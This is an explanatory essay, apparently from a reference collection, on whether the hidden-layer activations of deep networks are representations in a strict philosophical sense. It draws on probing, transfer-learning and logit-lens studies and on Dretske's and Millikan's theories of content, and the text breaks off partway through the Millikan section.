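# Whether intermediate features of deep networks count as internal representations

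## Hidden layers and the two senses of "representation"

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "boat", by passing numbers through a series of simple stages called layers. Machine-learning researchers routinely call the numbers in the middle layers "representations" of the input. Outside the field, a representation is usually understood to be about something and can be wrong about it. A map of a town, for example, is wrong if it puts the station on the wrong street. Philosophers, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers disagree about whether anything inside a deep network represents the world in that way, or whether "representation" is just a convenient name for the numbers in its middle layers.

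### Layers, weights and activations

The smallest working part of a network is the unit. A unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. A common choice is max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The result is the unit's activation. A layer is a set of units side by side, and their activations, listed in order, form a vector called the layer's activation. Any layer between the input and the output is a hidden layer, or intermediate layer, and a network with several of them is "deep".

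Mathematically the whole thing is a chain of functions, each applied to the result of the last. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, writes it in roughly this form, here for three layers:

f(x) = g₃(g₂(g₁(x; W₁); W₂); W₃)

Here x is the input, W₁ is the table of weights on the connections into the first layer, g₁ is the calculation that layer performs, and so on. In a plain chain like this, the third layer depends on the photograph only through the second layer's activation. If two photographs produce exactly the same activation in the second layer, the network must give them the same answer, however different they look.

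Weights and activations are easy to confuse, but Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023) point out in *Rejecting Cognitivism* that the weights stay fixed after training, while a pattern of activations always belongs to one input. When a trained network processes a series of photographs, each hidden layer produces a new vector for each photograph, using the same weights. Most of the argument about representation concerns activations, since a state representing the water in one photograph would have to be present when the network processes that photograph and absent otherwise.

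Training sets the network's weights, which start out random. The network computes answers for many examples with known labels. A procedure called backpropagation then works backwards from the errors, layer by layer, to find how a small change in each weight would alter the total error. Each weight moves slightly in the direction that reduces the total error, and the cycle repeats. Nobody specifies at any stage what a hidden unit should respond to.

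Transformers, the networks behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, differ from the plain chain in one way that matters for this subject. A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each. Its layers do not replace that vector. They add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream and treat it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. Each layer has two parts, an attention module, which mostly moves information from one token's position to another's, and a small network (the "multi-layer perceptron" or MLP) that works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, unroll the sum, which after two layers comes to

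h₂ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂)

where h₀ is the vector for the token as it enters, a₁ and m₁ are what the first layer's attention module and MLP add, and a₂ and m₂ are the second layer's additions. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) Anything an early layer adds therefore stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. When researchers speak of a language model's activation "at layer 20", they usually mean the residual stream at that depth, a vector that may have anywhere from hundreds to tens of thousands of entries.

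### Where the word came from

Long before deep learning, computer scientists used "representation" in a modest sense. It meant the format of stored information, as when a digital computer represents the number 8 as the binary string 1000 (Poldrack 2020, *The physics of representation*). Neuroscientists used the word in a richer sense, in which neurons represent a feature of the world when their activity varies systematically with it, as the firing of certain cells in the hippocampus varies with an animal's location. Both senses influenced the vocabulary of neural networks, whose inventors were partly trying to model the mind.

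*Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, is one of the field's founding documents. It begins with networks that connect inputs straight to outputs. Such a network tends to give similar answers to similar inputs, so it cannot learn a task in which the least similar inputs need the same answer. The textbook case is exclusive-or, where the output should come on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Adding one hidden unit is enough to fix this. Both inputs feed the hidden unit and the output unit with weights of 1. The hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5, so it comes on only when both inputs are on. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5 and receives the hidden unit's signal with a weight of −2. It therefore gets 1 and comes on when one input is on, but gets 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and stays off when both are on.

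Rumelhart and colleagues' chapter, whose report version dates from September 1985, describes hidden units as supplying "a recoding (i.e., an internal representation) of the input patterns". It states that in networks without hidden units "there is no internal representation". So the term here means little more than an intermediate re-expression of the input that helps the network get to the answer.

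Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) go further in their better-known paper of the following year, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, where they write that hidden units "come to represent important features of the task domain". A feature here is a property of the inputs. Later literature often uses "feature" to mean the part of the network that responds to the property, which causes much confusion. They also write that deciding when the hidden units should be active "amounts to deciding what these units should represent". That sounds like a claim that the units stand for something, and the paper includes an accompanying experiment.

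The experiment used two identically shaped family trees, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in all. The trees yield 104 facts, each a triple of person, relationship, person. One such fact is that Victoria's husband is James. Given the first two terms, the network had to produce the third. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked Victoria as English or as belonging to a particular generation. The 24 person units fed a group of six hidden units. After the network was trained on 100 of the 104 facts, the researchers examined the weights into those six units. One unit mainly separated the English from the Italians, another varied with generation, and a third varied with the branch of the family. The network also produced the correct answers for the four facts left out of training.

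The four correct answers are good evidence that the network had picked up structure common to the two trees, since memorising 100 separate facts would not have supplied them. They are weaker evidence about any one unit. Rumelhart and colleagues report that a unit "encodes" generation because its weights correspond to generation, but they do not report altering that unit alone to see which answers would change. Much of the later debate is about how much such correspondences can show without evidence from interventions of this kind.

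By the 2010s, "representation" had become part of the name of a field, representation learning, and one of the field's main conferences is the International Conference on Learning Representations. In a *Nature* review, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) define representation learning as methods that let a machine take in raw data and "automatically discover the representations needed for detection or classification". Before this, engineers had to design by hand the measurements that a recognition system would use. According to LeCun and colleagues, the first layer of an image network typically detects edges, the second detects small arrangements of edges, and later layers detect parts of familiar objects and then the objects themselves.

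Beckmann and colleagues, who reject the representational reading altogether, argue that neural networks grew out of a tradition opposed to the idea that thinking consists of manipulating symbols that stand one-to-one for things, and that researchers later read that idea back into them. The early papers only partly support this history. Work on backpropagation used the word "represent" from the start, but Rumelhart and colleagues meant a pattern spread over several units, which is quite different from one symbol per thing. Beckmann and colleagues also acknowledge in a footnote that network researchers of the 1980s were already seeking a reconciliation with the symbolic view.

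### The broad sense and the strict sense

Two quite different claims can hide behind the sentence "deep networks have internal representations".

In the broad sense, a representation is any activation pattern in a hidden layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that the word can be used this loosely in machine learning, for "any intermediate activation pattern", whether or not the pattern has the specific function of encoding something. In this sense, every network with a hidden layer has internal representations by definition, even a newly initialised one with random weights that can't yet do anything. No one disputes this claim, and no experiment could count against it.

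In the strict sense, a representation is an internal state that stands for something, that the system uses as standing for it, and that can be wrong about it. Philosophers do not fully agree on these conditions, but they agree that correlation is not enough. The width of a tree's rings varies with past rainfall, and a scientist can work out the rainfall from the rings, yet few people would say that the tree represents rainfall. Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that tracking a feature of the world is usually not enough for a network's state to represent it, and that the state must also play the right kind of role in the system. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that finding a mapping from a model's internal states to some state of affairs does not establish that the model represents it.

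The dispute is about the strict sense. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* is probably right that people don't mean the word only in the broad sense, but choose it because they assume the patterns do a representational job. Landau and Keren accept the engineering usage. They worry about a researcher who measures something about activation patterns, calls them representations by convention, and then draws a conclusion that would follow only if the patterns were about something.

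Some authors distinguish the two senses differently, which can make them appear to have settled the question. Duede separates a functional conception, on which representations are mechanisms with identifiable effects on behaviour, from a relational one, on which a model represents a target by resembling it, corresponding to it or denoting it. He calls the question of whether networks have representations in the functional sense "trivial" and answers that of course they do. But the strict sense demands more than an effect on behaviour. The second bias weight in a thermostat's control program affects behaviour without obviously being about anything. On the relational question, Duede thinks a trained network as a whole does represent its target, in the way a highly idealised scientific model does, but that the evidence does not justify a general belief that individual units or layers represent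 individual aspects of it.

Neutral terms help to describe hidden layers without assuming that they represent anything. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares concepts of representation across several disciplines, uses "internal state" for measured activity that may or may not qualify as a representation, and gives the activation of hidden units as a typical example. "Activation" is just as neutral, since saying that a layer's activation differs between two photographs leaves open whether it represents anything in either.

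The question matters in practice because claims to read what a model is considering depend on its activations being representations in the strict sense. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for turning the activations of its model Claude into English sentences, and introduces activations as numbers that "encode Claude's thoughts". On one set of programming problems, the sentences indicated in 26% of cases that Claude was aware it was being evaluated. If activations are representations only in the broad sense, they have no content that such a sentence could describe correctly. Anthropic cautions that the sentences can be wrong and looks for independent evidence before fully relying on them.

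### Boats, cars and water

Suppose a network learns to distinguish photographs of boats from photographs of cars. In its training set, most of the boats are afloat and most of the cars are on roads. The only labels are "boat" and "car". After training, a researcher examines a middle layer and finds a direction along which activations are high when the photograph contains water.

A direction is a line in the space of a layer's activations, and an activation's projection on it measures how far the activation extends along that line. In a layer of three units, for example, a direction might be (0.6, 0, 0.8). If a harbour scene produces the activation (2, 0, 1), its projection is the sum of the entry-by-entry products, 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 2.0. A street scene that produces (0, 3, 0.5) has a projection of only 0.4. The arithmetic is the same in real layers, which have hundreds or thousands of units.

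Something close to this has happened. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a winning method in the PASCAL VOC image-recognition competition that recognised boats by water, trains by rails, and horses by a copyright watermark common on the horse pictures. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) compares an older type of classifier that relied on such cues with a deep network on the same task. Heatmaps of the pixels that contributed most to each decision showed that the older classifier relied on the water at the bottom of the picture, and the deep network on the outline of the boat. So a network that recognises boats need not depend on water, even where water would be a good enough cue. However, the heatmaps show only how pixels influence the answer, which does not establish what any hidden activation stands for.

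In the broad sense, (2, 0, 1) in the invented case is a representation of the harbour photograph simply because it is a hidden activation. Whether the direction represents anything in the strict sense is still undecided. It is strong when there is water, but in these photographs it is also strong when there is a boat, and quite possibly when the lower half of the picture is smooth and blue. The direction might represent any of these, or nothing. Pictures of a boat on a trailer in a dry car park or a car in a flooded street would help to separate these possibilities, but the training set has hardly any of either.

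## Splitting a network into a feature extractor and a classifier

Engineers often describe a deep network as a feature extractor, which turns a photograph into a list of measurements, followed by a classifier, which uses the measurements to pick a label. Anyone can describe any network this way and put the split at any layer, so describing it this way doesn't show that the network contains a representation, even though the measurements look like a description of the photograph that the classifier uses.

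### Where to cut

In symbols, the split is

f(x) = g(F(x))

where F is the feature extractor, g is the classifier, and h = F(x) is the activation at the cut. A three-layer chain can be cut after its first layer, which leaves two layers for g, or after its second, which leaves one. There are also two trivial cuts, which Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2022), in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, include as special cases. If F does nothing, the "features" are the raw pixels and the whole network is the classifier. If g does nothing, the "features" are the network's answers. A chain of L layers therefore has L + 1 cuts, and the equation holds exactly at every one of them.

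A cut must include everything that passes from the feature extractor to the classifier. In a transformer, a cut after layer 20 must include the residual stream at every token's position, because later attention modules can use information from any position. Other networks have skip connections, which carry an early activation past several layers, and a cut must also include any activations they carry across it.

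Engineers usually split a network in one of two places. Older image networks such as LeNet-5 and VGG begin with convolutional layers, in which each unit responds to a small patch of the picture and the same weights apply to every patch. They end with a few fully connected layers, in which each unit receives every output of the previous layer. Many engineers call the convolutional part the feature extractor. Others split the network just before its last layer, whatever layers come earlier. The standard VGG-16 has three fully connected layers, so its second-to-last layer is part of the classifier under the first convention but supplies the features under the second. Hada and colleagues call their own split "an operational definition", since nobody trained the network as two parts, and they note that the distinction is less clear in ResNets, a family of networks with skip connections.

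They also show that a very different kind of classifier can replace the network's own. They took a VGG-16 that sorts photographs into 16 classes and trained a decision tree on the 8,192 activations of its last convolutional layer. The tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, each based on a weighted combination of some of the activations. It used only 1,366 of the activations and misclassified 7.90% of the test photographs, against 6.79% for the full network. The activations at that layer, at least, are therefore useful to more than the layers trained with them.

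The terms "extractor" and "classifier" easily suggest that early layers describe and late layers reason. Beckmann and colleagues find throughout the field the view that the first layers compute relevant features and the last layers combine them in "some form of 'reasoning'". Barratt (2017), in *InterpNET*, goes further and writes that intermediate features "represent concrete steps in the network's reasoning". He tested the idea on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, paired with sentences in which people had described distinguishing marks such as a white belly. He trained a classifier, then trained a text generator to produce such sentences from the classifier's activations. With activations from two hidden layers, the generator scored 37.9 on METEOR, a measure of similarity to the human sentences, compared with 32.2 for one that received only the image features.

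Barratt takes the difference as substantial evidence that the activations contain the reasoning behind the classification. However, a generator given only the final class probabilities achieved about half of the improvement, with a score of 35.0. Once the generator has the species, it can produce what people usually write about that species. The human sentences also describe birds, not the classifier's computations, so even a perfect score would not show that the text matched the steps the classifier took.

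### The same outputs from different features

Even after choosing where to cut the network, we cannot determine what the features are from the network's behaviour alone. Suppose a layer of two units has the activation h = (3, 1) for a photograph of a harbour, and the classifier scores "boat" using the weights w = (2, −1), which gives 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. Suppose the first unit varies with the amount of water in the picture and the second with the amount of road. A natural interpretation is that the network measures water and road separately and counts road as evidence against a boat.

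Now multiply the features by the matrix

A = [[1, 1], [1, −1]]

which replaces the two activations with their sum and their difference. The harbour's features become (3 + 1, 3 − 1) = (4, 2). To compensate, the new classifier first applies the inverse matrix, A⁻¹ = ½[[1, 1], [1, −1]], which recovers the old features. Folding that step into the weights gives wA⁻¹ = (0.5, 1.5), and the score is 0.5 × 4 + 1.5 × 2 = 5, as before.

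This works for every input and every invertible matrix A. Let the new extractor be F′(x) = AF(x) and the new classifier g′(h) = g(A⁻¹h). Then

g′(F′(x)) = g(A⁻¹AF(x)) = g(F(x)) = f(x)

The two versions give the same answer to every photograph, but in the new version no unit measures water, and no unit counts as evidence against a boat, because both weights are positive. A statement about what a single unit does can therefore be true of one network and false of another with the same outputs.

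Statements about the layer as a whole are less affected by the change. Half the sum of the new activations is (4 + 2)/2 = 3, the old water measurement, so water is still available along a direction even though no unit is devoted to it. In general, if a weighted sum can extract a quantity from h, another weighted sum can extract it from Ah.

A network's input-output function does not determine the distances between its activations. *Sheaves as a Framework for Understanding and Interpreting Model Fit* (Kvinge, Joslyn and colleagues, 2021) states the usual assumption about image feature extractors, that two photographs with nearby activations probably have similar content. Suppose three photographs have activations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the second is closest to the first. If we multiply the first unit's activation by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the outputs stay the same,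 but the second photograph is now 10 units from the first, and the third is closest. Distances in a trained network may well be informative, but this has to be checked.

There is less freedom if the new version has to be an ordinary network of the same kind. ReLU, the function max(0, z), acts on each unit separately and never outputs a negative number. For a street scene with h = (1, 3), the "difference" unit would have to output 1 − 3 = −2, which a ReLU unit cannot do. If a layer's activations can take any non-negative values, then both A and A⁻¹ must turn every list of non-negative numbers into another such list. A can therefore only reorder the units and multiply each by a positive number. So the units of a standard ReLU layer are its preferred axes, up to order and scale. This is a good reason to look at individual units in such a layer, though they need not measure anything people have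 a word for.

The residual stream of a transformer has no such axes. Each module reads from the stream through one matrix and adds its result back through another. Applying an invertible matrix A to everything written into the stream, and A⁻¹ to everything read out of it, would leave every module's input unchanged. If the model rescales the stream in the common way, by dividing each vector by its length, A must be a rotation or reflection, because these preserve length. A high value in the 512th entry for harbour scenes therefore means little unless there is some further reason to single out that entry.

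### How far early layers transfer

If a network really divides into a feature extractor and a classifier, the layers before the split should be useful for many tasks, and there should be a recognisable place where extraction ends. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, tested the first expectation by moving layers from one network to another, which is called transfer learning. They randomly divided the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into two sets of 500, A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first n layers of the A network, froze their weights, added new randomly initialised layers on top and trained those on B. As a control, they did the same with the first n layers of the B network.

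A network trained on B in the ordinary way had an accuracy of 62.5%, and copying the first two layers from A caused almost no loss. Later layers transferred less well. Copying seven layers lowered accuracy by 8%, and the drop reached 25% when A contained man-made things and B natural ones. So the early layers were fairly general, while later layers were increasingly tied to the categories they had been trained on.

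In the control, Yosinski and colleagues copied and froze the lower layers of the B network, then retrained the rest on B. Accuracy unexpectedly fell when the cut came after layers 3 to 6, and fell most after 4 and 5. The original upper layers had worked with these same lower layers, but retraining did not recover an equally good solution. Yosinski and colleagues attribute this to co-adaptation, meaning that neighbouring layers had adjusted to each other during training in ways that one side could not relearn alone. This fits poorly with the idea that a network consists of a separate feature extractor and classifier. At those cuts, the activations look less like a general description that any classifier could use and more like intermediate results suited to one particular set of later layers.

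In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a separate linear classifier on the activations of each layer of a network, without retraining the network itself. Each classifier computes a weighted sum of the activations for every category and picks the category with the highest sum. Researchers also use such classifiers, called probes, to test what information a layer carries. On ImageNet, the error for ResNet-50 was 99% from the raw pixels, 94% after the first of the 16 blocks they measured, 57% after the twelfth and 31% after the last. The error rose only once, from 76% to 77%, and its steady decline shows no apparent boundary between feature extraction and classification.

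The improvement comes from the form of the information, since each layer in a chain receives only the previous layer's output and so cannot add information about the photograph. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same kind of file printed as rows of digits, which a person on the savannah could not interpret in time to react. They also point out that training directly pushes only the last layer towards a form that a linear classifier can use. In the middle layers, this form arises "only as a by-product".

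They also built a 128-layer network to recognise handwritten digits, with a skip connection that bypassed the first half. The network trained successfully, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the bypassed layers. The activations of those layers still count as representations in the broad sense.

### How much the late layers do

The claim that late layers do the reasoning can also be tested, by preventing them from learning. In *Fix your classifier*, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2018) fixed the weights of the last layer before training. They gave each category an arbitrary weight vector perpendicular to the others, and let the layer learn only an overall scale and one constant per category. ResNet-50 reached 75.3% accuracy on ImageNet with either a fixed or a learned classifier. Fixing the classifier lowered accuracy only from 65.9% to 65.4% in ShuffleNet, a compact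 network with more than half its weights in the last layer.

In these networks, the earlier layers learned to map each category's photographs towards the direction the classifier had been given for that category. The direction for "boat" was arbitrary. That alone does not count against representation, since the English word for boats is arbitrary too. But it shows that the final classifier need not contribute any learned reasoning about what the features mean.

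Language was an exception. Hoffer and colleagues got poor results when they used random perpendicular vectors for the words in a small language model. They then used fixed word vectors from an existing method that places related words near each other, and the model reached a perplexity of 81.2, compared with 74.1 with learned vectors. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) They suggest that language differs because words, unlike the categories in an image benchmark, have many similarities that a good classifier must reflect.

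Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, found that many of a network's later layers often add little accuracy. They trained networks on small photographs, mostly from CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and used linear probes to find the layer at which accuracy came within 5% of its final value. In the 19-layer VGG-19 this was layer 7, well inside the convolutional part. In the 34-layer ResNet-34 it was layer 20 on CIFAR-10, but layer 29 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. They call the layers up to this point the extractor and the rest the tunnel. Inside the tunnel of VGG-19, the activations for each category clustered more tightly, until a layer's activations varied along only about as many dimensions as there were categories.

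That compression hurts performance on other tasks. When Masarczyk and colleagues trained probes on ten categories that the network had never seen, the best layer was usually the last one before the tunnel. They also trained a VGG-19 on five of the CIFAR-10 categories and then on the other five, saving its layers after each stage. The first extractor scored 92.0% on the first task with its own tunnel and 92.5% with the tunnel from the second stage. This suggests, but only weakly, that the tunnel does little reasoning about particular categories, because the second tunnel started from the first one's weights and tunnel layers change little during training. The tunnel's training still matters, since accuracy fell sharply when the researchers reset its weights to their values before training.

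The effect also depends heavily on the training data. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained 64 image networks and fitted 8,604 probes. For each network, they compared the second-to-last layer with the best layer on unfamiliar datasets. In 39 networks the second-to-last layer kept less than 80% of the best accuracy, which they defined as a strong tunnel, while four networks had practically no tunnel. Training on more categories, sharper pictures, and randomly cropped and flipped images all weakened the tunnel. Cropping and flipping alone raised the accuracy kept from 64% to 78%. Among widely used networks trained on the full ImageNet, only ResNet-50 had a tunnel. So where a network stops building generally useful features, if it does, depends partly on its training data.

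### The best layer in language models

Language models are trained to predict the next token, but engineers also use them to produce embeddings of whole sentences, which a simpler program can then sort or search. They usually took the embedding from the last layer. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several models on 32 tasks, including classification and clustering. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle.

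Their explanation is that the last layers specialise in the training task. They checked this on image transformers. AIM, which learns by predicting the next patch of an image, also did best in its middle layers, while four models trained with other methods kept improving up to the last layer.

Later papers also find that the last layer is often not the best, but they disagree about which one is. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy dips in the middle of the network and usually peaks in the last few layers. *ReverseEOL* (2026) finds the second-to-last layer at or near the best in most of its tests. In *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026), the best layers were 20 to 27 of 32 for LLaMA-2 and closer to the end for Qwen-3. In *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026), jina-embeddings-v4 did best with token vectors from its final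 layer, by more than 2.5 points, while another model scored almost the same with layer 20 (80.16) as with the last (80.10). These studies build their embeddings in different ways, which probably explains some of the disagreement.

The largest comparison so far suggests that the choice of where to cut within a layer matters, as well as the choice of layer. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran more than 144,000 probe evaluations on 15 vision models and nine language models, with up to eight places to cut inside each layer. For the language models, a good fixed choice was the rescaling step just before the MLP, about 60% of the way through the network. It beat the residual stream at the last layer by 2.44 points on average. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 57.6% with the residual stream at the last layer, 58.3% with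 the residual stream about 60% of the way through, and 61.1% with the rescaling step at that same depth.

This rescaling step was part of the best location in eight of the nine models. The step adds no information to the vector it rescales, yet the probe also did better on its output than on the original vector. As in the lion example, the probe does better when information is in a convenient form. One plausible reason is that Odonnat and colleagues average the vectors of all the tokens in a text, and without rescaling, a few very long vectors could dominate the average.

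Their vision results also help to explain why the best place to split a network varies. The advantage of choosing a better location than the last layer's output grew with the difficulty of the new dataset (a rank correlation of 0.87). For sketches and other pictures far from the training photographs, intermediate layers often did best. After the researchers trained a model further on the new data, accuracy instead rose steadily towards the last layers. The best layer therefore depends on how the new task relates to what the network was trained to do.

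### The logit lens

These experiments train a new classifier for each cut, while the logit lens reuses the one the network already has. A language model's last step compares the final residual stream with a weight vector for each token in its vocabulary, which gives each token a score called a logit. The logit lens applies this step to the residual stream of an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. In the notation of the split, it combines F from an earlier cut with g from the last cut.

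The method makes sense because transformer layers add to the stream instead of replacing it. Suppose the final stream is (3, 1) and the weights for the token "boat" are (2, −1), so the score is again 5. If the stream at an earlier layer was (1, 2), the later layers added (2, −1). Without the rescaling step, the lens gives the earlier layer a score of 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0, and the later additions contribute 2 × 2 − 1 × (−1) = 5. Repeating this at every layer shows how the score for "boat" builds up through the network.

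An earlier layer that scores 0 may still carry information about boats, along a direction that the final classifier ignores and a later layer converts. A variant called the tuned lens tries to allow for this by training a small correction for each layer before applying the final classifier. *What do your logits know?* (2026) finds that the tuned lens still loses a lot of information. Predicting properties of the input, such as how noisy it was, directly from the residual stream typically worked best at an intermediate layer. But the logits produced by applying the tuned lens to intermediate layers almost always predicted these properties significantly worse than the model's final logits did.

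A high score is ambiguous too. If the lens ranks "boat" first at layer 20, the stream there already favours "boat" as the output. This may be because the stream carries information about a boat, or only because "boat" is a likely continuation of the sentence. The lens can't distinguish these cases because it only measures how close a layer is to a particular output.

### From a useful embedding to a representation

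The most common practical argument for internal representations comes from transfer learning. An engineer runs photographs through a trained network, keeps the activations from one layer as embeddings, and trains a small classifier on them for a task the network wasn't trained on. Proponents infer from the classifier's success that the network must have represented whatever the new task is about. Beckmann and colleagues reply that the embeddings are representations for the engineer. Whether or not that reply succeeds, the argument as stated would also justify false conclusions.

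Alain and Bengio also probed a small digit-recognition network before training, when all its weights were random. The linear classifier's error was 8% at the start of the network and fell to 2% further in. By the engineer's argument, this untrained network represents digits. The list of pixels does too, because it is the embedding produced by the trivial cut at the input, and a simple classifier can already get most of the digits right from it. Few people who hold that trained networks have representations in the strict sense would want to accept either conclusion.

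A defender can reply that trained layers should be compared with random ones, and that trained layers do much better on harder tasks. When Yosinski and colleagues used random weights for the first three or more layers of their ImageNet network, accuracy fell nearly to chance, though they caution that other settings might have helped. Layers copied from a very different task did much better than random ones. When they copied layers trained on one task, A, and then trained the whole network on another, B, it was on average 1.6% more accurate than a network trained only on B. Networks that started with layers from B and trained for just as long showed no such gain, so the extra training time was not the cause.

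This reply supports the conclusion that training makes layers sensitive to properties that the original labels did not cover, in a form that a simple classifier can use. That conclusion is stronger than the broad sense of "representation" requires, since it could have turned out false. It still falls short of the strict sense, because in a transfer experiment the new classifier uses the activations, and the original classifier may ignore the property that makes them useful. Poor transfer also does not show that a layer represents nothing, since the activations of the co-adapted layers worked well in the original network but were a poor starting point for a new upper half.

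The equation f(x) = g(F(x)) shows that the photograph can affect the answer only through h. It does not show that h's role is to describe the photograph to the classifier, since the equation is also true when the weights are random or when h is the photograph itself. Calling F a "feature extractor" adds that role as an unstated assumption.

Suppose an engineer takes the direction that responds strongly to water in the network that tells boats from cars, and uses it to sort photographs of lakes from photographs of deserts. It would probably work very well, and it would work equally well if the boat classifier gave that direction a weight of zero.

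## What philosophers require of an internal representation

Few philosophers would say that a direction in the boat classifier represents water for that network if the network does not use it, however much information about water it carries. Philosophers of mind have argued since about 1980 over what a state needs, besides carrying information, to count as a representation. Most of them had animals and simple devices in mind. They have not agreed on one answer, but most of their answers share a few conditions, which some philosophers have recently turned into tests for networks.

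### Carrier and content

Every representation has a carrier, which does the representing, and a content, which is what the representation is about. Philosophers usually call the carrier the "vehicle". On a street map, the carrier is a pattern of ink and the content is the layout of the streets. In the boat network, the candidate carrier is the activation along one direction, and a candidate content is that the photograph contains water.

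The distinction between carrier and content separates two uses of "feature". *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's forum post, finds both in a single well-known paper on image networks, which sometimes uses the word for parts of the network that weights connect and sometimes for things like the heads of dogs. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* argues that the distinction also separates two lines of research. One is about content, such as whether a language model represents facts about real things or only patterns among words, and the other is about carriers, such as whether the model does so with single units or with directions.

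The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) distinguishes two further questions about content: why a state has any content at all, and why it has the particular content it has. Someone who denies that networks have representations in the strict sense is answering the first question, by saying that hidden activations have no content. But the second question has caused most of the trouble in the philosophical literature.

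### The shared conditions

A representation has to carry information about what it represents. The usual measure is mutual information,

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about a property Z, in bits, before anyone looks at the activation h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose half of the photographs contain water, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Suppose also that the activation along the water direction is either high or low, and that either value points to the right answer 90% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is then about 0.47 bits, so the activation carries about 0.53 bits of information about water.

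Yetman (2025) notes in *Representation in large language models* that if X carries information about Y in this sense, then Y also carries information about X. Rainfall carries as much information about tree rings as the rings carry about rainfall, but nobody thinks rainfall represents tree rings.

Nearly every account breaks the symmetry by requiring that the system use the state, which means responding to it because of the information it carries. A tree fails this condition because scientists use the information in its rings but the tree does not. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which its owner can use to find a street or to soak up spilled milk. Only the first use depends on how the lines on the map relate to the streets. In an old mechanical thermostat, by contrast with the tree, a strip made of two metals bends as the room cools and closes a switch that turns on the furnace. The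 thermostat heats the room at the right times only because the bending varies with the temperature.

A representation must also be able to be wrong. A frog snaps at small dark things that move past it, which in a pond are mostly insects. It also snaps at a pellet that an experimenter moves past it, which we would naturally call a mistake. If a state represented whatever causes it, though, the frog's state would mean "fly or pellet", because pellets cause it too, and the frog would have been right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such a theory turns every apparent error into a correct representation.

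Finally, calling the state a representation should explain something that a purely causal account leaves out. This condition is especially hard for networks to meet, because their causal account is already complete. Anyone with the weights can list every multiplication between the photograph and the word "boat". Defenders of representation reply that such a list leaves out what different cases have in common. Yetman borrows the example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder under many different conditions. Its movements differ each time, so an explanation in terms of muscles and nerves would also differ. A single explanation based on the squirrel's goal and its sense of where things are covers every case.

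### Dretske: information plus a function

Fred Dretske began with a strict notion of information that he called indication. A state indicates a condition only if the condition holds and, given normal background circumstances, the state guarantees it. An indicator therefore cannot be wrong. If a faulty doorbell rings by itself, the ring does not indicate a visitor. People still take it to mean that someone is at the door because, as Feser (2010) explains in a discussion of Dretske, the doorbell's function is to indicate visitors. Dretske concluded that a representation is a state whose function is to indicate something. A state can fail to perform its function, just as a heart or a doorbell can, so a representation can be wrong.

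The doorbell gets its function from people. Dretske wanted functions that did not depend on anyone's purposes, and he found one source of them in learning. In the version Stich summarises, an animal has an internal state C that happens to indicate some condition F. Conditioning then links C to a movement M. From then on, C causes M because C indicates F, and indicating F has become C's function.

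The standard difficulty is that the function is often unclear. Dretske illustrated it with ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets line up with the Earth's magnetic field and so steer the bacteria down into mud with little oxygen, where they can survive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. This looks like an error if the magnets' function is to indicate where the oxygen is low, but if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have performed it. The same problem arises for the frog, whose state might have the function of indicating insects or small dark moving things.

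Dretske replied that an animal that can learn any number of new cues for the same distant thing must represent the thing itself, since no fixed list of cues could be the content. Philosophers dispute whether this argument works. It also seems to imply that an animal's inborn senses cannot misrepresent anything, and Dretske later appears to have stopped treating such learning as a general requirement. In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function does not produce representation at all, although he thinks its failure points towards a better theory.

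### Millikan: what the consumer needs

Ruth Millikan shifted attention from a state's causes to its effects. On her account, a representation always stands between a producer, which makes it, and a consumer, which responds to it, and natural selection or learning has shaped the two to work together. *Teleosemantics* gives the example of monkeys that climb trees when they hear one alarm call and look up when they hear another. Climbing helps if there is a leopard and looking up helps if there is an eagle, so the first call represents a leopard and the second an eagle.

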